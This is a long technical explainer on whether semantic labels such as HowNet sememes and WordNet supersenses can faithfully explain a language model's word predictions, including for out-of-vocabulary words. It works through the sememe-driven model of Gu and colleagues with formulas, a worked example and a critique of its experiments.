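# Explaining a language model's predictions with semantic labels, including for words outside its vocabulary

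## What does it mean to explain a prediction with semantic labels?

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to words based on the surrounding text. It usually outputs a word or part of a word. Some language models also predict semantic labels, which are human-readable units of meaning, such as "person", "fruit" or "currency", drawn from a fixed list. A person can read the labels next to the predicted word and take them as a reason for it, for example that the model ranked "dollars" first because a currency fit the context. The model can still predict labels when the correct word is outside its vocabulary. Whether the labels count as reasons depends on how the model produces both the labels and the word.

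### From text to a probability for each word

The probability of a sentence is the probability of its first word, multiplied by that of the second word given the first, and so on. A language model therefore only needs to repeat one operation, which is to compute a probability for every word that could come next, given the words so far. *Language Modeling with Sparse Product of Sememe Experts* (Gu, Yan and colleagues, 2018) divides this operation into two parts.

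In the first part, a neural network reads the words in order and turns them into a context vector, a list of numbers that summarises the text so far. In the standard networks that Gu and colleagues used for comparison, the list was 650 or 1,500 numbers long. The network learns how to compute these numbers during training, and nobody assigns a meaning to any single one.

In the second part, the model compares the context vector with each word it can output. Every word in the vocabulary has its own list of numbers, the word's output vector. The model multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the products, which gives the word a score. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities:

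P(w) = exp(g · w) / Σ exp(g · w′)

Here g is the context vector, w is the output vector of the candidate word, and the sum runs over all words w′ in the vocabulary. The exponential makes every score positive, and the division makes the results add up to 1. If a vocabulary had only three words, with scores of 2, 1 and 0, their exponentials would be about 7.4, 2.7 and 1, and their probabilities would be about 67, 24 and 9 percent. Training adjusts the numbers in the model so that the word that actually came next gets a higher probability.

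Gu and colleagues worked with recurrent networks, which process a text one word at a time. Current language models mostly use transformers instead, but the last step is the same. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) describe this step as a product between the network's summary at one position and one row of numbers per vocabulary entry. Models that fill a gap in the middle of a sentence instead of continuing it also finish with a score for each entry.

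Only the vocabulary entries in this calculation have names, so a reader who wants to know why "dollars" scored highest finds hundreds of unlabelled numbers.

### Words outside the vocabulary

The softmax sums over a fixed list, so the developers have to choose it before training. Gu and colleagues trained their models on one month of the Chinese newspaper *People's Daily*, with a vocabulary of 13,476 entries. *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (2015) gives 30,000 to 50,000 words as the typical limit for neural translation systems of that time. New text contains words that are not on such a list. According to *Spell Once, Summon Anywhere* (2018), often 5 to 10 percent of the words in text held back for testing never occurred in the training data.

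Word-level models dealt with this through the unknown-word token. Before training, developers replaced every rare word in the text with the same symbol and added that symbol to the vocabulary. Gu and colleagues did this to all words that occurred fewer than five times. The symbol has an output vector and a probability like any other entry. A high probability for it means only that a rare word probably comes next, because a politician's surname, a chemical's name and a village's name all share the entry.

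The loss is easy to see in translated text. One French output in *Addressing the Rare Word Problem in Neural Machine Translation* (2014) begins with "le", "de" and "à", each followed by the unknown-word token. The right translation can depend on what kind of word is missing. *Neural Name Translation Improves Neural Machine Translation* (2016) gives an example in which Judy chases something "with" an unknown word. The correct Chinese translation depends on whether that word is a person's name or a feature of the thing she is chasing, but the token is the same in both cases. Mielke, Alyafeai and colleagues (2021), in *Between words and characters*, add that novel words are often central to a text's meaning, and that developers cannot reasonably discard rare words in languages with many word forms.

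Most developers have since moved to sub-word tokens, which are pieces of words. The model can build a rare word from several pieces, so it hardly needs the unknown-word token any more. But many words still have no vocabulary entry of their own. The probability of an unfamiliar name's first piece gives little indication of whether the name belongs to a minister or a river, so a label for the whole word would add information here too.

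### Senses, sememes, supersenses and concepts

A word's spelling is a poor guide to its meaning, even when the word is in the vocabulary. "Apple" can mean a fruit or a brand, and each meaning is called a sense. Only the fruit sense fits after "In the orchard, I pick", an example from Gu and colleagues. An ordinary model has one entry for both senses, so a high probability for "apple" doesn't distinguish between them. The number of senses depends on the dictionary. Gu and colleagues use two for "apple", while *Representation Learning for Natural Language Processing* (Liu, Lin and Sun, 2020) shows an entry with four: the computer, the phone, the fruit and the tree.

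That four-sense entry comes from HowNet, a database that breaks each sense down into sememes, which linguists treat as the smallest units of meaning. Liu and colleagues give the example of "man", whose meaning combines human, male and adult. Replacing adult with child gives "boy". Some linguists believe that a limited, closed set of sememes can compose the meanings of all words, and HowNet is a practical attempt to write that set down. Zhendong Dong and his son Qiang Dong built it by hand in the 1990s and published it in 1999. They extracted candidate sememes from the meanings of thousands of Chinese characters, merged and filtered them, and then described each word sense with those that remained. *Incorporating Chinese Characters of Words for Lexical Sememe Prediction* (2018) gives the entry for "ironsmith", in which the main sememe is human, modified by occupation, metal and industrial.

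The January 2019 version of HowNet had 2,187 sememes for 229,767 senses, and it covered more than 100,000 words each in Chinese and English. The number of sememes varies slightly between releases; *SememeLM* (2024) reports 2,196 in the open version. Some sememes hardly express a meaning. Gu and colleagues point out that the Chinese word for "with" has one that only marks it as a function word. The list reflects its makers' judgement, and another pair of lexicographers would probably have drawn it up differently.

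WordNet, an English database begun at Princeton University in 1985 under the psychologist George Miller, instead groups words into about 117,000 sets of synonyms, each of which stands for one concept. Its lexicographers sort these sets into 45 files by part of speech and subject, according to the manual page for WordNet's *lexnames*. Researchers in language processing use the files as broad categories of meaning and call them supersenses. *SenseBERT* (Levine, Lenz and colleagues, 2019) lists 26 for nouns, 15 for verbs, three for adjectives and one for adverbs. "Sword" has only the supersense noun.artifact. "Bass" has several, including noun.food, noun.animal and noun.person, because it can mean a fish or a singer.

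A sememe is one component of a word sense, and a typical sense has several. A supersense describes the whole sense much more coarsely, with a single category. For instance, all adverbs fall into one category, so *Adverbs Revisited* (2025) proposes a finer classification.

More recent work uses the term "concept", which Madsen and colleagues define as a variable paired with a description. The model computes with the variable, and someone can modify it to change the output. The description is for people and consists of a short label, a one-sentence explanation and some characteristic words. Madsen and colleagues extracted a library of over 33,000 concepts from millions of documents. The concepts range from broad themes such as politics to narrow units such as ranked-choice ballot counting.

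Both parts of this definition also apply to sememes and supersenses. Each has a name from the dictionary that people can read and a number inside the program that is learned in training. A clear name does not guarantee that the number behaves as the name suggests.

### Why a label might explain a prediction

Gu and colleagues motivate their model with a sentence whose last word is missing: "The U.S. trade deficit last year is initially estimated to be 40 billion". A reader may first realise that the missing word must be a unit, then that it must be a unit of currency, and then, because the sentence is about the United States, that it must be an American one, which leaves "dollars". Each step shortens the list of candidates. Knowing that the unit is a currency rules out tonnes and kilometres, and knowing that it is American rules out yen.

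HowNet's entry for the Chinese word for "dollar" is close to this reasoning. It lists the sememes unit, money and US, along with commerce and finance. A model that predicted these sememes before the word would show readers something like the steps above, in terms people already understand.

Labels would also help when a model predicts the wrong word or when the right word is outside its vocabulary. If a model predicted "yen" instead of "dollars", the labels unit and currency would show that it had only the country wrong. If "dollars" were absent from the vocabulary, a word-level model could at best predict the unknown-word token, but the labels unit, currency and American would together nearly identify the word.

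Gu and colleagues offer all this as an intuition about readers. It does not establish that a network takes the same steps. A network trained on a lot of financial news could predict "dollars" more directly, because the word so often follows "billion" in articles about the United States. Whether the calculation uses "currency" at all depends on how the model is built.

### Where the label sits

Developers can build a model that computes labels from the context vector and then uses them to compute the word. The sememe-driven model of Gu and colleagues does this, going from sememes to senses to words. Steerling-8B, the language model of Madsen and colleagues, does it with a layer of named concepts between the main network and the word scores. Changing a label's value in such a model can change the probabilities of the words.

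A model can also predict the label alongside the word. SenseBERT, a variant of the gap-filling model BERT, multiplies the same output vector by two tables of numbers, one to score words and one to score the 45 supersenses. It calculates each set of scores without using the other, so overwriting the supersense scores at this last step would not change the word scores. The two predictions still tend to agree because they come from the same vector, which training shaped for both tasks.

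Researchers can also extract the label afterwards from a model trained only to predict words. They often use a probe, a small, separate classifier that learns to predict a label, such as whether a currency comes next, from the network's internal numbers. Madsen and colleagues stress that a probe's success shows only that the information is present, since a probe can be perfectly accurate even when the model does not use the feature.

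On a screen, the result may look the same in all three arrangements: the word "dollars", with the label "currency" next to it.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish plausible explanations, which people find convincing, from faithful ones, which accurately reflect how the model reached its prediction. An explanation can have either property without the other. They give the example of a system with an extra component that learned from human-written justifications to write its own for each decision. Its justifications will resemble those people write, but nothing guarantees that they match the calculation behind the decision.

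A semantic label can also be plausible without being faithful to how the model made its prediction. "Currency" correctly describes the word "dollars" and suits a sentence about a trade deficit, so a reader has good reason to accept it. But these facts about English don't show whether the label contributed a great deal to the word's score or nothing at all. A label next to a wrong word can mislead in the same way, since it may suggest reasoning that the model never followed.

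The difference between a plausible explanation and a faithful one matters when people act on explanations. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's actual reasoning. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome in such a case.

Asking people whether semantic labels look right measures how plausible the labels are. It can't show whether they reflect how the model made its prediction, because people who could see that wouldn't need the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg also reject testing explanations against human-made correct answers, because those answers reflect what people think the model should do. Counting how often the predicted sememes match HowNet's entry for the correct word therefore measures the labels' accuracy but doesn't show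 what role they played in the prediction.

Usefulness is no better a test. Jacovi and Goldberg describe an imaginary system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when the answer is wrong. Users would learn to trust the nicer-looking explanations and would make better decisions, even though the highlighting had nothing to do with how the system reached its answers.

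A label on the path to the word has a stronger claim to being faithful, because the model computes with it. But Jacovi and Goldberg warn against assuming that a model designed to be interpretable gives faithful explanations. They give the example of attention weights, which control how much a network draws on each part of its input. Some researchers considered these weights interpretable by design until later experiments cast doubt on their faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg also expect that no explanation will be completely faithful, because every explanation simplifies the process it describes. They propose treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, which may differ between models, tasks and even single inputs. For semantic labels, this means asking how much of the score for "dollars" depends on the label "currency", and in which sentences.

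## How does the sememe-driven language model get from labels to words?

The sememe-driven model of Gu and colleagues computes words from its labels, so a reader can trace what each label adds to a word's score. They kept the recurrent network that produces the context vector g and replaced only the step from g to the words. The model computes a number for every sememe, uses these numbers to compute a probability for every word sense, and then adds up the probabilities of each word's senses.

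### A gate for each sememe

Every sememe k has a gate q_k, a number between 0 and 1:

q_k = σ(g · v_k + b_k)

Here v_k is a list of numbers as long as the context vector, and b_k is a single number that shifts the result up or down. The model learns both separately for each sememe during training. It scores v_k against g the same way it scores a word's output vector, then adds b_k. The sigmoid function, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)), maps the result to a number between 0 and 1. A result of 2.2 gives a gate of about 0.9, and −2.2 gives about 0.1. Gu and colleagues use these gate values to illustrate the orchard sentence, with 0.9 for the sememe fruit and 0.1 for computer.

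Each gate q_k is interpreted as the probability that the next word contains sememe k. Unlike word probabilities in a softmax, the roughly 2,000 gates need not add up to 1, so the gates for unit, money and US can all be near 1 before "dollars".

Gu and colleagues justify this by assuming that sememes occur in the next word independently of each other once the context is known, because minimal units of meaning do not overlap. The assumption is doubtful. HowNet annotates "dollar" with commerce, finance and money together, so a word that has one of these sememes is much more likely to have the others. This dependence hardly affects the calculation, since the model never combines its gates into a joint probability, but it matters more to someone who reads the gates as probabilities.

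### A score for each sense

The next step is based on Geoffrey Hinton's product of experts, a method that multiplies the probabilities from several small models. Each sememe is an expert that scores only the senses HowNet annotates with it. The fruit expert, for example, scores "pear" and the fruit sense of "apple" but not "keyboard". In the newspaper data that Gu and colleagues used, a word connects to 3.4 sememes on average and a sememe to about 22 senses. Most sememes cover fewer than ten senses, so a few very general ones must cover a great many.

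Expert k scores sense s with a bilinear function:

gᵀ U_k w_s

The sense has an output vector w_s, and the sememe has a matrix U_k, which is a table of numbers. An ordinary output layer pairs each number in g only with its counterpart in the output vector. The matrix lets the model pair every number in g with every number in w_s, and its entries determine how much each pairing counts. Two experts with different matrices can therefore score the same word differently in the same context.

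The score of a sense is the sum of what its sememes contribute, with each contribution scaled by the sememe's gate:

score(s) = Σ q_k · C_k,s · gᵀ U_k w_s

The sum runs over the sememes of sense s. C_k,s is a normalisation constant. In the version that Gu and colleagues chose, it is 1 divided by the number of sememes in the sense, which turns the sum into an average. "Dollar" has five sememes, so each counts for a fifth. Without the constant, senses with more sememes in HowNet would tend to have scores further from zero because they have more terms to add. An alternative version also gives less weight to sememes that cover many senses, but it performed worse.

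A softmax over all senses turns the scores into probabilities, and the probability of a word is the sum over its senses:

P(s) = exp(score(s)) / Σ exp(score(s′))

P(w) = Σ P(s), over the senses s of the word w

A gate near 0 brings its sememe's contribution to a sense's score close to 0, but this doesn't rule out the sense. A sense with a score of 0 still has an exponential of 1, which is larger than that of any sense with a negative score. An open gate can also make a sense less likely, if the bilinear score it multiplies is negative.

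### Shared matrices and shared word vectors

A separate matrix for every sememe would make the model enormous. If each vector has 650 numbers, a single matrix has 422,500 entries, and 2,000 sememes would need about 845 million. Gu and colleagues instead mixed every sememe's matrix from the same few basis matrices:

U_k = Σ α_k,r Q_r

All sememes share the basis matrices Q_r, but each sememe has its own mixing weights α, which are positive and add up to 1. Most of the models had five basis matrices, with about 2.1 million entries in total at the smaller vector size.

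Sharing the five basis matrices limits what each expert can contribute. For a given context and word, the matrices yield five scores that are the same for every sememe, and each expert only takes its own weighted average of them. Apart from their links in HowNet, sememes therefore differ mostly in their gates, since each sememe has 650 learned weights in its gate and five in its expert.

The model also uses fewer parameters through weight tying, a common practice in which a word has the same vector when the network reads it and when the output layer scores it. Gu and colleagues extended this to senses, so all senses of a word share one vector. In the model, apple the fruit and Apple the brand differ only in the sememes that HowNet attaches to them. If HowNet gave two senses of a word the same sememes, the model would assign them the same probability in every context.

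Different words can also share sememes. If fruit were the only sememe HowNet listed for "pear" and for the fruit sense of "apple", the same gate would scale both scores. Their word vectors would determine which word scored higher, and the gate could only widen or narrow the difference.

### A worked example

Suppose the vocabulary has three words with four senses in total, and every sense has only one sememe, so the normalisation constant is 1. The text so far is "In the orchard, I pick". The gates are 0.9 for fruit and 0.1 for computer. The bilinear score is 3 for both senses of "apple" and 2 for "pear" and "keyboard".

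| Sense | Gate | Bilinear score | Gate × score | Exponential | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| apple (fruit) | 0.9 | 3 | 2.7 | 14.88 | 0.63 |
| pear (fruit) | 0.9 | 2 | 1.8 | 6.05 | 0.26 |
| apple (computer) | 0.1 | 3 | 0.3 | 1.35 | 0.06 |
| keyboard (computer) | 0.1 | 2 | 0.2 | 1.22 | 0.05 |

Dividing each exponential by their total, 23.50, gives the last column. The two senses of "apple" together have a probability of 0.69, compared with 0.26 for "pear" and 0.05 for "keyboard". "Pear" and "keyboard" have the same bilinear score, so the gates alone make "pear" about five times as likely.

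### Multiplying the experts gives a different answer

Gu and colleagues' derivation doesn't quite produce their formula for the senses. They begin with a softmax for each expert, which turns its gated scores into probabilities over its own senses. They then make the probability of a sense proportional to the product of the probabilities from all its experts. They present the formula with the summed scores as the same calculation written out in full.

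The two would be equal if the divisors in the experts' softmaxes cancelled. Each divisor is a sum over one expert's senses, and it appears in the product only for senses that have that expert's sememe. "Pear" is divided by the fruit expert's sum and "keyboard" by the computer expert's sum, so neither sum cancels when the model compares the two words.

In the worked example, the difference is large. The fruit expert would give 0.71 of its probability to "apple" and 0.29 to "pear", and the computer expert would give 0.52 to "apple" and 0.48 to "keyboard". Adding these probabilities for each word and rescaling the totals to sum to 1 gives 0.62 for "apple", 0.24 for "keyboard" and 0.14 for "pear". "Keyboard" now ranks above "pear" in an orchard, although the fruit gate is nine times as large, because each expert distributes a total of 1 however large its gate is. The formula with the summed scores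 fits the orchard illustration better. Anyone who rebuilds the model from the paper has to choose between the two formulas.

### How the gates learn

Training the sememe-driven model reduces its loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next, averaged over the training text. An ordinary language model has the same loss. The loss doesn't compare the gates with HowNet's entry for the correct word, so nothing directly trains the fruit gate to open before fruit. Gu and colleagues emphasise that HowNet's information enters only through the connections between sememes and senses.

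These connections still influence what the gates learn. To predict "pear", "peach" and "apple" after sentences about orchards, the model has to raise these words' scores, which all pass through the fruit gate. Training therefore adjusts the gate's weights for many fruit words and few other words, which is a good reason to expect the gate to learn to respond to contexts that suit fruit.

Training can also push a gate in the wrong direction. Suppose the correct word in the worked example were "pear". A loss that trained the gates to predict sememes would open the fruit gate further, since a pear is a fruit. The actual loss would lower the gate, because a larger gate also multiplies the higher score of "apple" and leaves "pear" with a smaller share. Training adjusts the bilinear scores at the same time and may correct the ranking there, but the example shows that the loss doesn't train the gate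 simply to predict whether the next word is a fruit.

The loss also doesn't determine the scale of a gate. A gate of 0.9 times a bilinear score of 3 gives 2.7, and so does a gate of 0.45 times a score of 6. A gate of 0.9 therefore doesn't have to mean that nine in ten words in such contexts are fruits, even though Gu and colleagues define it as a probability.

The model could even predict words without relying on its labels. If every gate kept the same value in every context, and the matrices only paired each number in g with its counterpart in w, the model would reduce to an ordinary language model with a bonus for words that have several senses. In Gu and colleagues' trained model, the gates do vary with context, since the leading sememes before "dollar" differ from those before a politician's name. But they vary because this improved the word predictions, and the loss had no separate term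 rewarding accurate labels.

### Earlier models with classes and trees

Researchers had put categories between the context and the word before, mainly to make training faster. In 2001 Goodman, in *Classes for Fast Maximum Entropy Training*, split the prediction into two models, one for the class of the next word and one for the word itself:

P(w) = P(class) · P(w | class)

According to the tutorial *Neural Machine Translation and Sequence-to-sequence Models* (2017), training is faster because the model scores only the classes and the words within the correct class. With 10,000 words in 100 equal classes, it computes 200 scores instead of 10,000. Goodman reported training up to 35 times faster than with one of the best earlier methods, usually with slightly better predictions.

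A tree takes the same idea further. The model reaches a word through a series of left-or-right decisions from the root, and the word's probability is the product of the decisions' probabilities. A balanced tree with 10,000 words needs about 14 decisions per word. Morin and Bengio (2005), in *Hierarchical Probabilistic Neural Network Language Model*, based such a tree on WordNet, so human knowledge of meaning shaped the path to each word. According to Mnih and Hinton (2008), in *A Scalable Hierarchical Distributed Language Model*, the result was about a hundred times faster than the model it was based on but predicted words considerably worse.

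The class-based model has one advantage over the sememe-driven model as a source of labels. Because each word belongs to one known class, its loss separates into two terms:

−log P(w) = −log P(class) − log P(w | class)

The first term directly trains the model to predict the class of the next word. If someone named the classes "fruit" and "currency", the model's probability for "fruit" would have a clear meaning, unlike the gate in the sememe-driven model.

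The sememe-driven model can describe a word much more fully than a class-based model can. A class-based model has to put "apple" under either fruit or brands, but in HowNet the word can have both senses, and each sense can have several sememes. Gu and colleagues wanted better and more interpretable predictions rather than speed. Their output layer saves no time because its softmax still runs over every sense.

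### The newspaper experiment

Gu and colleagues tested the model on their month of *People's Daily*, using 734,000 words for training, 10,000 for tuning and 19,000 for testing. They needed a HowNet entry for every word, so they split words missing from HowNet into shorter words that it contains. They also shuffled the sentences before dividing them, so training and test sentences can come from the same article. All the models had this advantage, so it doesn't favour the sememe-driven one, but the scores are probably better than they would be on a different month's news. The experiment is very small by today's standards and mostly of historical interest.

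Gu and colleagues measured perplexity, the exponential of the loss. A model with a perplexity of 100 is as uncertain on average as if it had to choose among 100 equally likely words, so lower is better. They attached different output layers to the same three networks. The first two were medium and large LSTMs, a common type of recurrent network, with weight tying. The third was AWD-LSTM, a stronger three-layer LSTM with several training refinements.

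| Output layer | Medium tied LSTM | Large tied LSTM | AWD-LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary softmax | 104.67 | 100.71 | 88.86 |
| Class-based softmax | 115.66 | 107.52 | not reported |
| Mixture of softmaxes | 98.12 | 94.40 | 92.76 |
| Sememe-driven | 97.32 | 93.60 | 87.66 |

On the medium network, sememes lowered the test perplexity by 7 percent, which means the geometric mean probability of the correct word rose from about 0.96 to 1.03 percent. On AWD-LSTM, they lowered perplexity by only 1.20 points. The class-based layer made predictions worse, and a tree-based layer made them even worse in the networks without weight tying. It raised the medium model's perplexity from 115.51 to 150.87. The tree arranged words by frequency and used no semantic knowledge.

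The mixture of softmaxes is the most informative comparison, because it improves predictions without any labels. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2017) designed it in *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* to remove a mathematical limit on ordinary output layers. The logarithms of the true probabilities form a table with a row for every context and a column for every word. An ordinary output layer has to reproduce each entry as the product of two lists of a few hundred numbers, one for the context and one for the word, which restricts how many independent patterns the table can contain. Yang and colleagues argue that real language has far more patterns, for example because "Korea" often follows "north" in articles on international politics but rarely in a textbook on American domestic history. Their model derives several context vectors from the same text, runs a softmax with each and takes a weighted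 average of the results.

On the medium network, the mixture improved by 6.55 points and the sememe-driven model by 7.35, with about the same number of parameters. The sememe-driven layer also avoids the limit that Yang and colleagues describe, because it multiplies each comparison by gates that depend on the context. Much of its improvement could therefore come from a more flexible calculation, regardless of what the sememes mean.

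The mixture made AWD-LSTM worse, so the results on that network seem to favour the sememes more clearly, but the mixture may have been difficult to train. Gu and colleagues had to lower its learning rate to keep training stable, and Yang and colleagues had earlier used their mixture to lower the same network's perplexity on English newspaper text from 57.3 to 54.44.

Even a large improvement in perplexity would not show that the labels explain anything, because perplexity depends only on the probability the model assigns to the correct word. If someone swapped the names of the fruit and computer gates after training, the probabilities and the perplexity would stay the same, but the explanations would become nonsense.

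### Does the content of the labels matter?

Gu and colleagues don't report training the same model with meaningless labels, which would show how much HowNet's knowledge contributes. Qin, Qi and colleagues (2019) ran such a test on a different kind of model in *Improving Sequence Modeling Ability of Recurrent Neural Networks via Sememes*. Their networks receive the sememes of each word they read but don't predict any for the next word. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. As a control, they gave each word as many random labels as it had sememes, drawn from a list the same size as the list of sememes.

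In a network that reads sentences in both directions, the most elaborate design tested reached an accuracy of 83.67 percent with sememes, 81.78 percent with random labels and 81.38 percent with no labels. A simpler design, which only appends the label information to each word's vector, reached 82.39 percent with sememes and 82.13 percent with random labels. HowNet's content therefore added 1.89 points in the first design and 0.26 in the second. It plausibly helped the sememe-driven language model too, but how much of the 7.35 points it accounts for is unknown.

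Gu and colleagues looked for the source of the gain by dividing up the test words. On the medium network, perplexity fell by about 6 percent for words with one sense, from 93.21 to 87.22, and by about 8 percent for words with several, from 121.18 to 111.88. The differences by number of sememes were larger. For words with fewer than two sememes on average, the perplexity fell by 4.3 percent, and for those with seven or more by 23.6 percent. In between, the reductions were 10.1 percent for two to four sememes and 16.5 percent for four to seven. (The paper prints a perplexity of 114.95 for the group with two to four, but the reduction it states implies about 144.95.)

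Gu and colleagues take this as a sign that words with richer descriptions benefit more, which fits the design. But the words with many sememes were also much harder to predict. The ordinary model had a perplexity of 623.71 on them, against 71.56 on the words with the fewest. The harder group probably contains many rare words, and the easier group many common function words. A more flexible output layer might help most with difficult words regardless of labels, and the paper doesn't give the same breakdown for the mixture of softmaxes.

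### Writing headlines

Gu and colleagues also tried the sememe-driven layer in a system that writes headlines for short Chinese news items. They trained it on 2.4 million pairs of articles and headlines from the social network Sina Weibo and tested it on 725 pairs. They compared it with a system of the same general design but an ordinary output layer, using ROUGE, which measures how much wording a generated headline shares with a human-written one. They suggest that sememes help because a headline often uses words that are missing from the article but share sememes with words in it.

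The gains were small, and their size differs between two versions of the paper. In the preprint, Gu and colleagues report single-word overlap scores of 38.2 for the ordinary layer and 38.8 with sememes. In the conference proceedings, they report 37.5 and 38.9. The ordinary layer's score differs by 0.7 points between the two versions, slightly more than the whole gain from sememes in the preprint.

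## What do the labels reveal about a word the model cannot name?

When the next word is outside the vocabulary, the sememe-driven model still computes a gate for every sememe, so a reader still has labels to look at. Gu and colleagues present this as an advantage and illustrate it with a sentence about the Albanian prime minister, whose name is not in the vocabulary. They also give an example where the correct word, "dollar", is in the vocabulary. This example is easier to judge because HowNet's entry for "dollar" lists the correct labels.

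| | Correct word: "dollar" | Correct word: the prime minister's name |
|---|---|---|
| Five likeliest words | dollar, comma, full stop, yen, and | inside, unknown-word token, at, tower, and |
| Five leading sememes | commerce, finance, unit, amount, proper name | politics, person, flowers, undertake, waters |

### "Dollar", a word in the vocabulary

The text before the gap is the start of the sentence about the U.S. trade deficit, with "40 billion" replaced by a symbol that stands for any number. The model ranked "dollar" first. Three of the model's top five sememes (commerce, finance and unit) are among the five that HowNet lists for "dollar". The other two that HowNet lists, money and US, are not in the model's top five.

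Five sememes drawn at random from 2,000 would include three or more of the right ones less than once in ten million tries, so luck can't explain the three matches. But random labels are a weak comparison, because "commerce" and "finance" suit almost any word in a sentence about a trade deficit.

The two missing sememes, money and US, matter most because they correspond to the last two steps in the reasoning that Gu and colleagues attribute to human readers. The labels in the list fit "yen", the fourth most likely word, about as well as "dollar", so they don't show why the model preferred "dollar". The gates for money and US may still have been high. The paper gives only the order of the gates, so the sixth could have been almost as high as the first.

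The leading sememes don't summarize the most likely words either. The Chinese word for "and", which also means "with", is among the top five words in both examples, but the function-word sememe that HowNet gives it is not among the top five sememes in either. Someone who saw only the labels for the trade sentence would not guess that a comma and a full stop ranked right after "dollar".

### The Albanian prime minister

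The other sentence is "Albanian Prime Minister", then the missing name, then "has signed an order". The model works from left to right, so it had processed only "Albanian Prime Minister" when it computed the labels.

Gu and colleagues claim that most of the five leading sememes characterise the name. A narrow majority of three plausibly do: "politics", "person", and "undertake", if it refers to holding an office. The other two, "flowers" and "waters", have no evident connection to a politician's name.

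The majority also depends on the judgement of Gu and colleagues. HowNet's entry for "dollar" fixed the right answers in advance, but for the name they picked out the helpful sememes themselves, already knowing what kind of word was missing. A reader who didn't know that would have no reason to keep "politics" and "person" and discard "flowers" and "waters".

The main example from Gu and colleagues shows how generous this kind of judgement can be. In the article, a student drove a BMW to the college entrance exam and was caught cheating. Just before the word "student", the top sememes were "exam", "study", "brand", "predict" and "higher". Gu and colleagues consider all of them except "predict" relevant to either the word or the context, and they count "brand" because the article mentions a BMW. They identify only "study" as part of HowNet's entry for "student". By this standard, a label can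 count as explaining the predicted word when it only repeats the subject of the article. The same may be true of "politics" and "undertake", which suit the title "Prime Minister" at least as well as the name after it.

### What the preprocessing does to names

Two steps in preparing the newspaper text affected names. Gu and colleagues replaced rare words with the unknown-word token, and they split words missing from HowNet using forward maximum matching. This method takes the longest dictionary entry that matches the start of the word, then repeats with the rest. With an English dictionary that lacked "Washington", it would produce "washing" and "ton". A model trained on the result would learn that "washing" often follows "President".

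Something like this may explain the strange words in the Albanian example. The usual mainland Chinese spelling of "Netanyahu", the name of an Israeli prime minister, begins with the characters for "inside" and "tower", which are two of the model's five most likely words. If the newspaper mentioned him often and HowNet lacked his name, the model would have learned to predict "inside" after "Prime Minister". The prediction would then make sense and look absurd only in translation.

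The labels for flowers and waters could have a similar origin. A model that learns to predict the first piece of a name will tend to open the gates for the sememes of that piece as an ordinary word. In the English example, a gate for cleaning might open before "Washington". Gu and colleagues don't investigate this, so it remains a guess. If it is right, some labels for names are by-products of splitting the names into pieces and have nothing to do with the people.

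The unknown-word token creates a further difficulty, because it stands for thousands of unrelated words and so has no natural sememes. The paper doesn't specify which ones the token received, a detail that only the published code can settle. There are several possibilities:

- With no sememes, the token would have a score of 0 in every context, and its probability would change only because other words' scores did.
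- With an artificial sememe of its own, rare words in the training text would mainly have trained that sememe's gate, not the gates for politics or person.
- With many ordinary sememes, every rare word would have trained the same gates, whether it was the name of a minister or a chemical.

In each case, the training text did not show that a particular rare word was a politician's name, because the unknown-word token had replaced it. The model must have learned to open the gates for politics and person from words it could name, such as the names of better-known politicians in similar sentences. This should carry over to unknown names, but it will work less well where the rare words in a context differ in kind from the common ones.

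### Expecting a category is not identifying a referent

The gates depend only on the words before the gap, so the five labels would have been the same for any prime minister of Albania, or even if the next word had been "yesterday". The labels describe the kind of word the model predicts after such a context. They give no information about the particular person or thing the missing word stands for.

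A reader may still work out who the prime minister was from the sentence, the date of the newspaper and some knowledge of Albanian politics. The label "politics" doesn't help with this, because the sentence already contains the words "Prime Minister".

A predicted label can also fit the context and still be wrong about the word. Suppose a character in a detective story drinks a glass of something with a rare name, which turns out to be a poison. Just before the name, a good language model would predict the label for beverages, because beverages usually follow "a glass of".

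Systems that predict sememes from information about the word itself come closer to describing what the word refers to. Li, Ren and colleagues (2018), in *Sememe Prediction*, trained a model to predict a word's sememes from its description in a Chinese online encyclopedia. Judged against HowNet, the model did better than amateur human annotators on a random part of the test set. *Lexical Sememe Prediction using Dictionary Definitions by Capturing Local Semantic Correspondence* (2020) describes a similar system that uses dictionary definitions. It far outperformed two earlier methods on 1,595 test words for which it had no learned vector. Splitting these words into familiar parts helped considerably, presumably because the parts of an ordinary Chinese word often hint at its meaning, unlike the parts of a foreign name.

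These experiments also show that researchers can measure the accuracy of sememes predicted for unknown words. Gu and colleagues could have removed some annotated words from the vocabulary and checked how often the model's top sememes before those words matched the HowNet annotations. Instead, they report the selected examples above and give no accuracy figure for unknown words.

### What the word probabilities already contain

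Even a good accuracy figure would need a comparison, because an ordinary language model also contains information about categories. Anyone with a copy of HowNet can extract it by adding up the probabilities of all the words that carry a label:

P(label) = Σ P(w), over the words w that carry the label

In the orchard example, the probabilities of the two fruit senses add up to 0.89 and the gate for fruit was 0.9, so a reader who knew the sum would learn almost nothing more from the gate. Any predicted label should be judged by the information it adds to such a sum.

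It could add something when words are ambiguous. If an ordinary model gave "apple" 0.69, "pear" 0.26 and "keyboard" 0.05, adding up the word probabilities for each label would give 0.95 for fruit and 0.74 for computer, because "apple" counts fully towards both. The sememe-driven model's sense probabilities give 0.89 and 0.11, which is much clearer. But this advantage comes from predicting senses, and the reader would get it by adding up the sense probabilities without looking at the gates.

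Adding up the probabilities of the words in a category leaves out the unknown-word token. Suppose that after "Prime Minister" an ordinary model gives 0.4 to that token, 0.3 to words for people and 0.3 to everything else. Words for people make up half the probability given to known words, so the simplest estimate is that an unknown word here also has a 50 percent chance of referring to a person. The true figure is probably higher, since most rare words after "Prime Minister" are likely to be names. A label that captured this difference would give a reader information that the word probabilities don't.

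Researchers could test for this by hiding words with known categories behind the token and comparing the gates with the simple estimate. They would also need to check how often politics and person are the top labels in other sentences from the same newspaper, because a label that appears before half of all words reveals little about any one of them. Gu and colleagues report neither check, so their example doesn't establish that the gates reveal more about the missing name than an ordinary model's output would.

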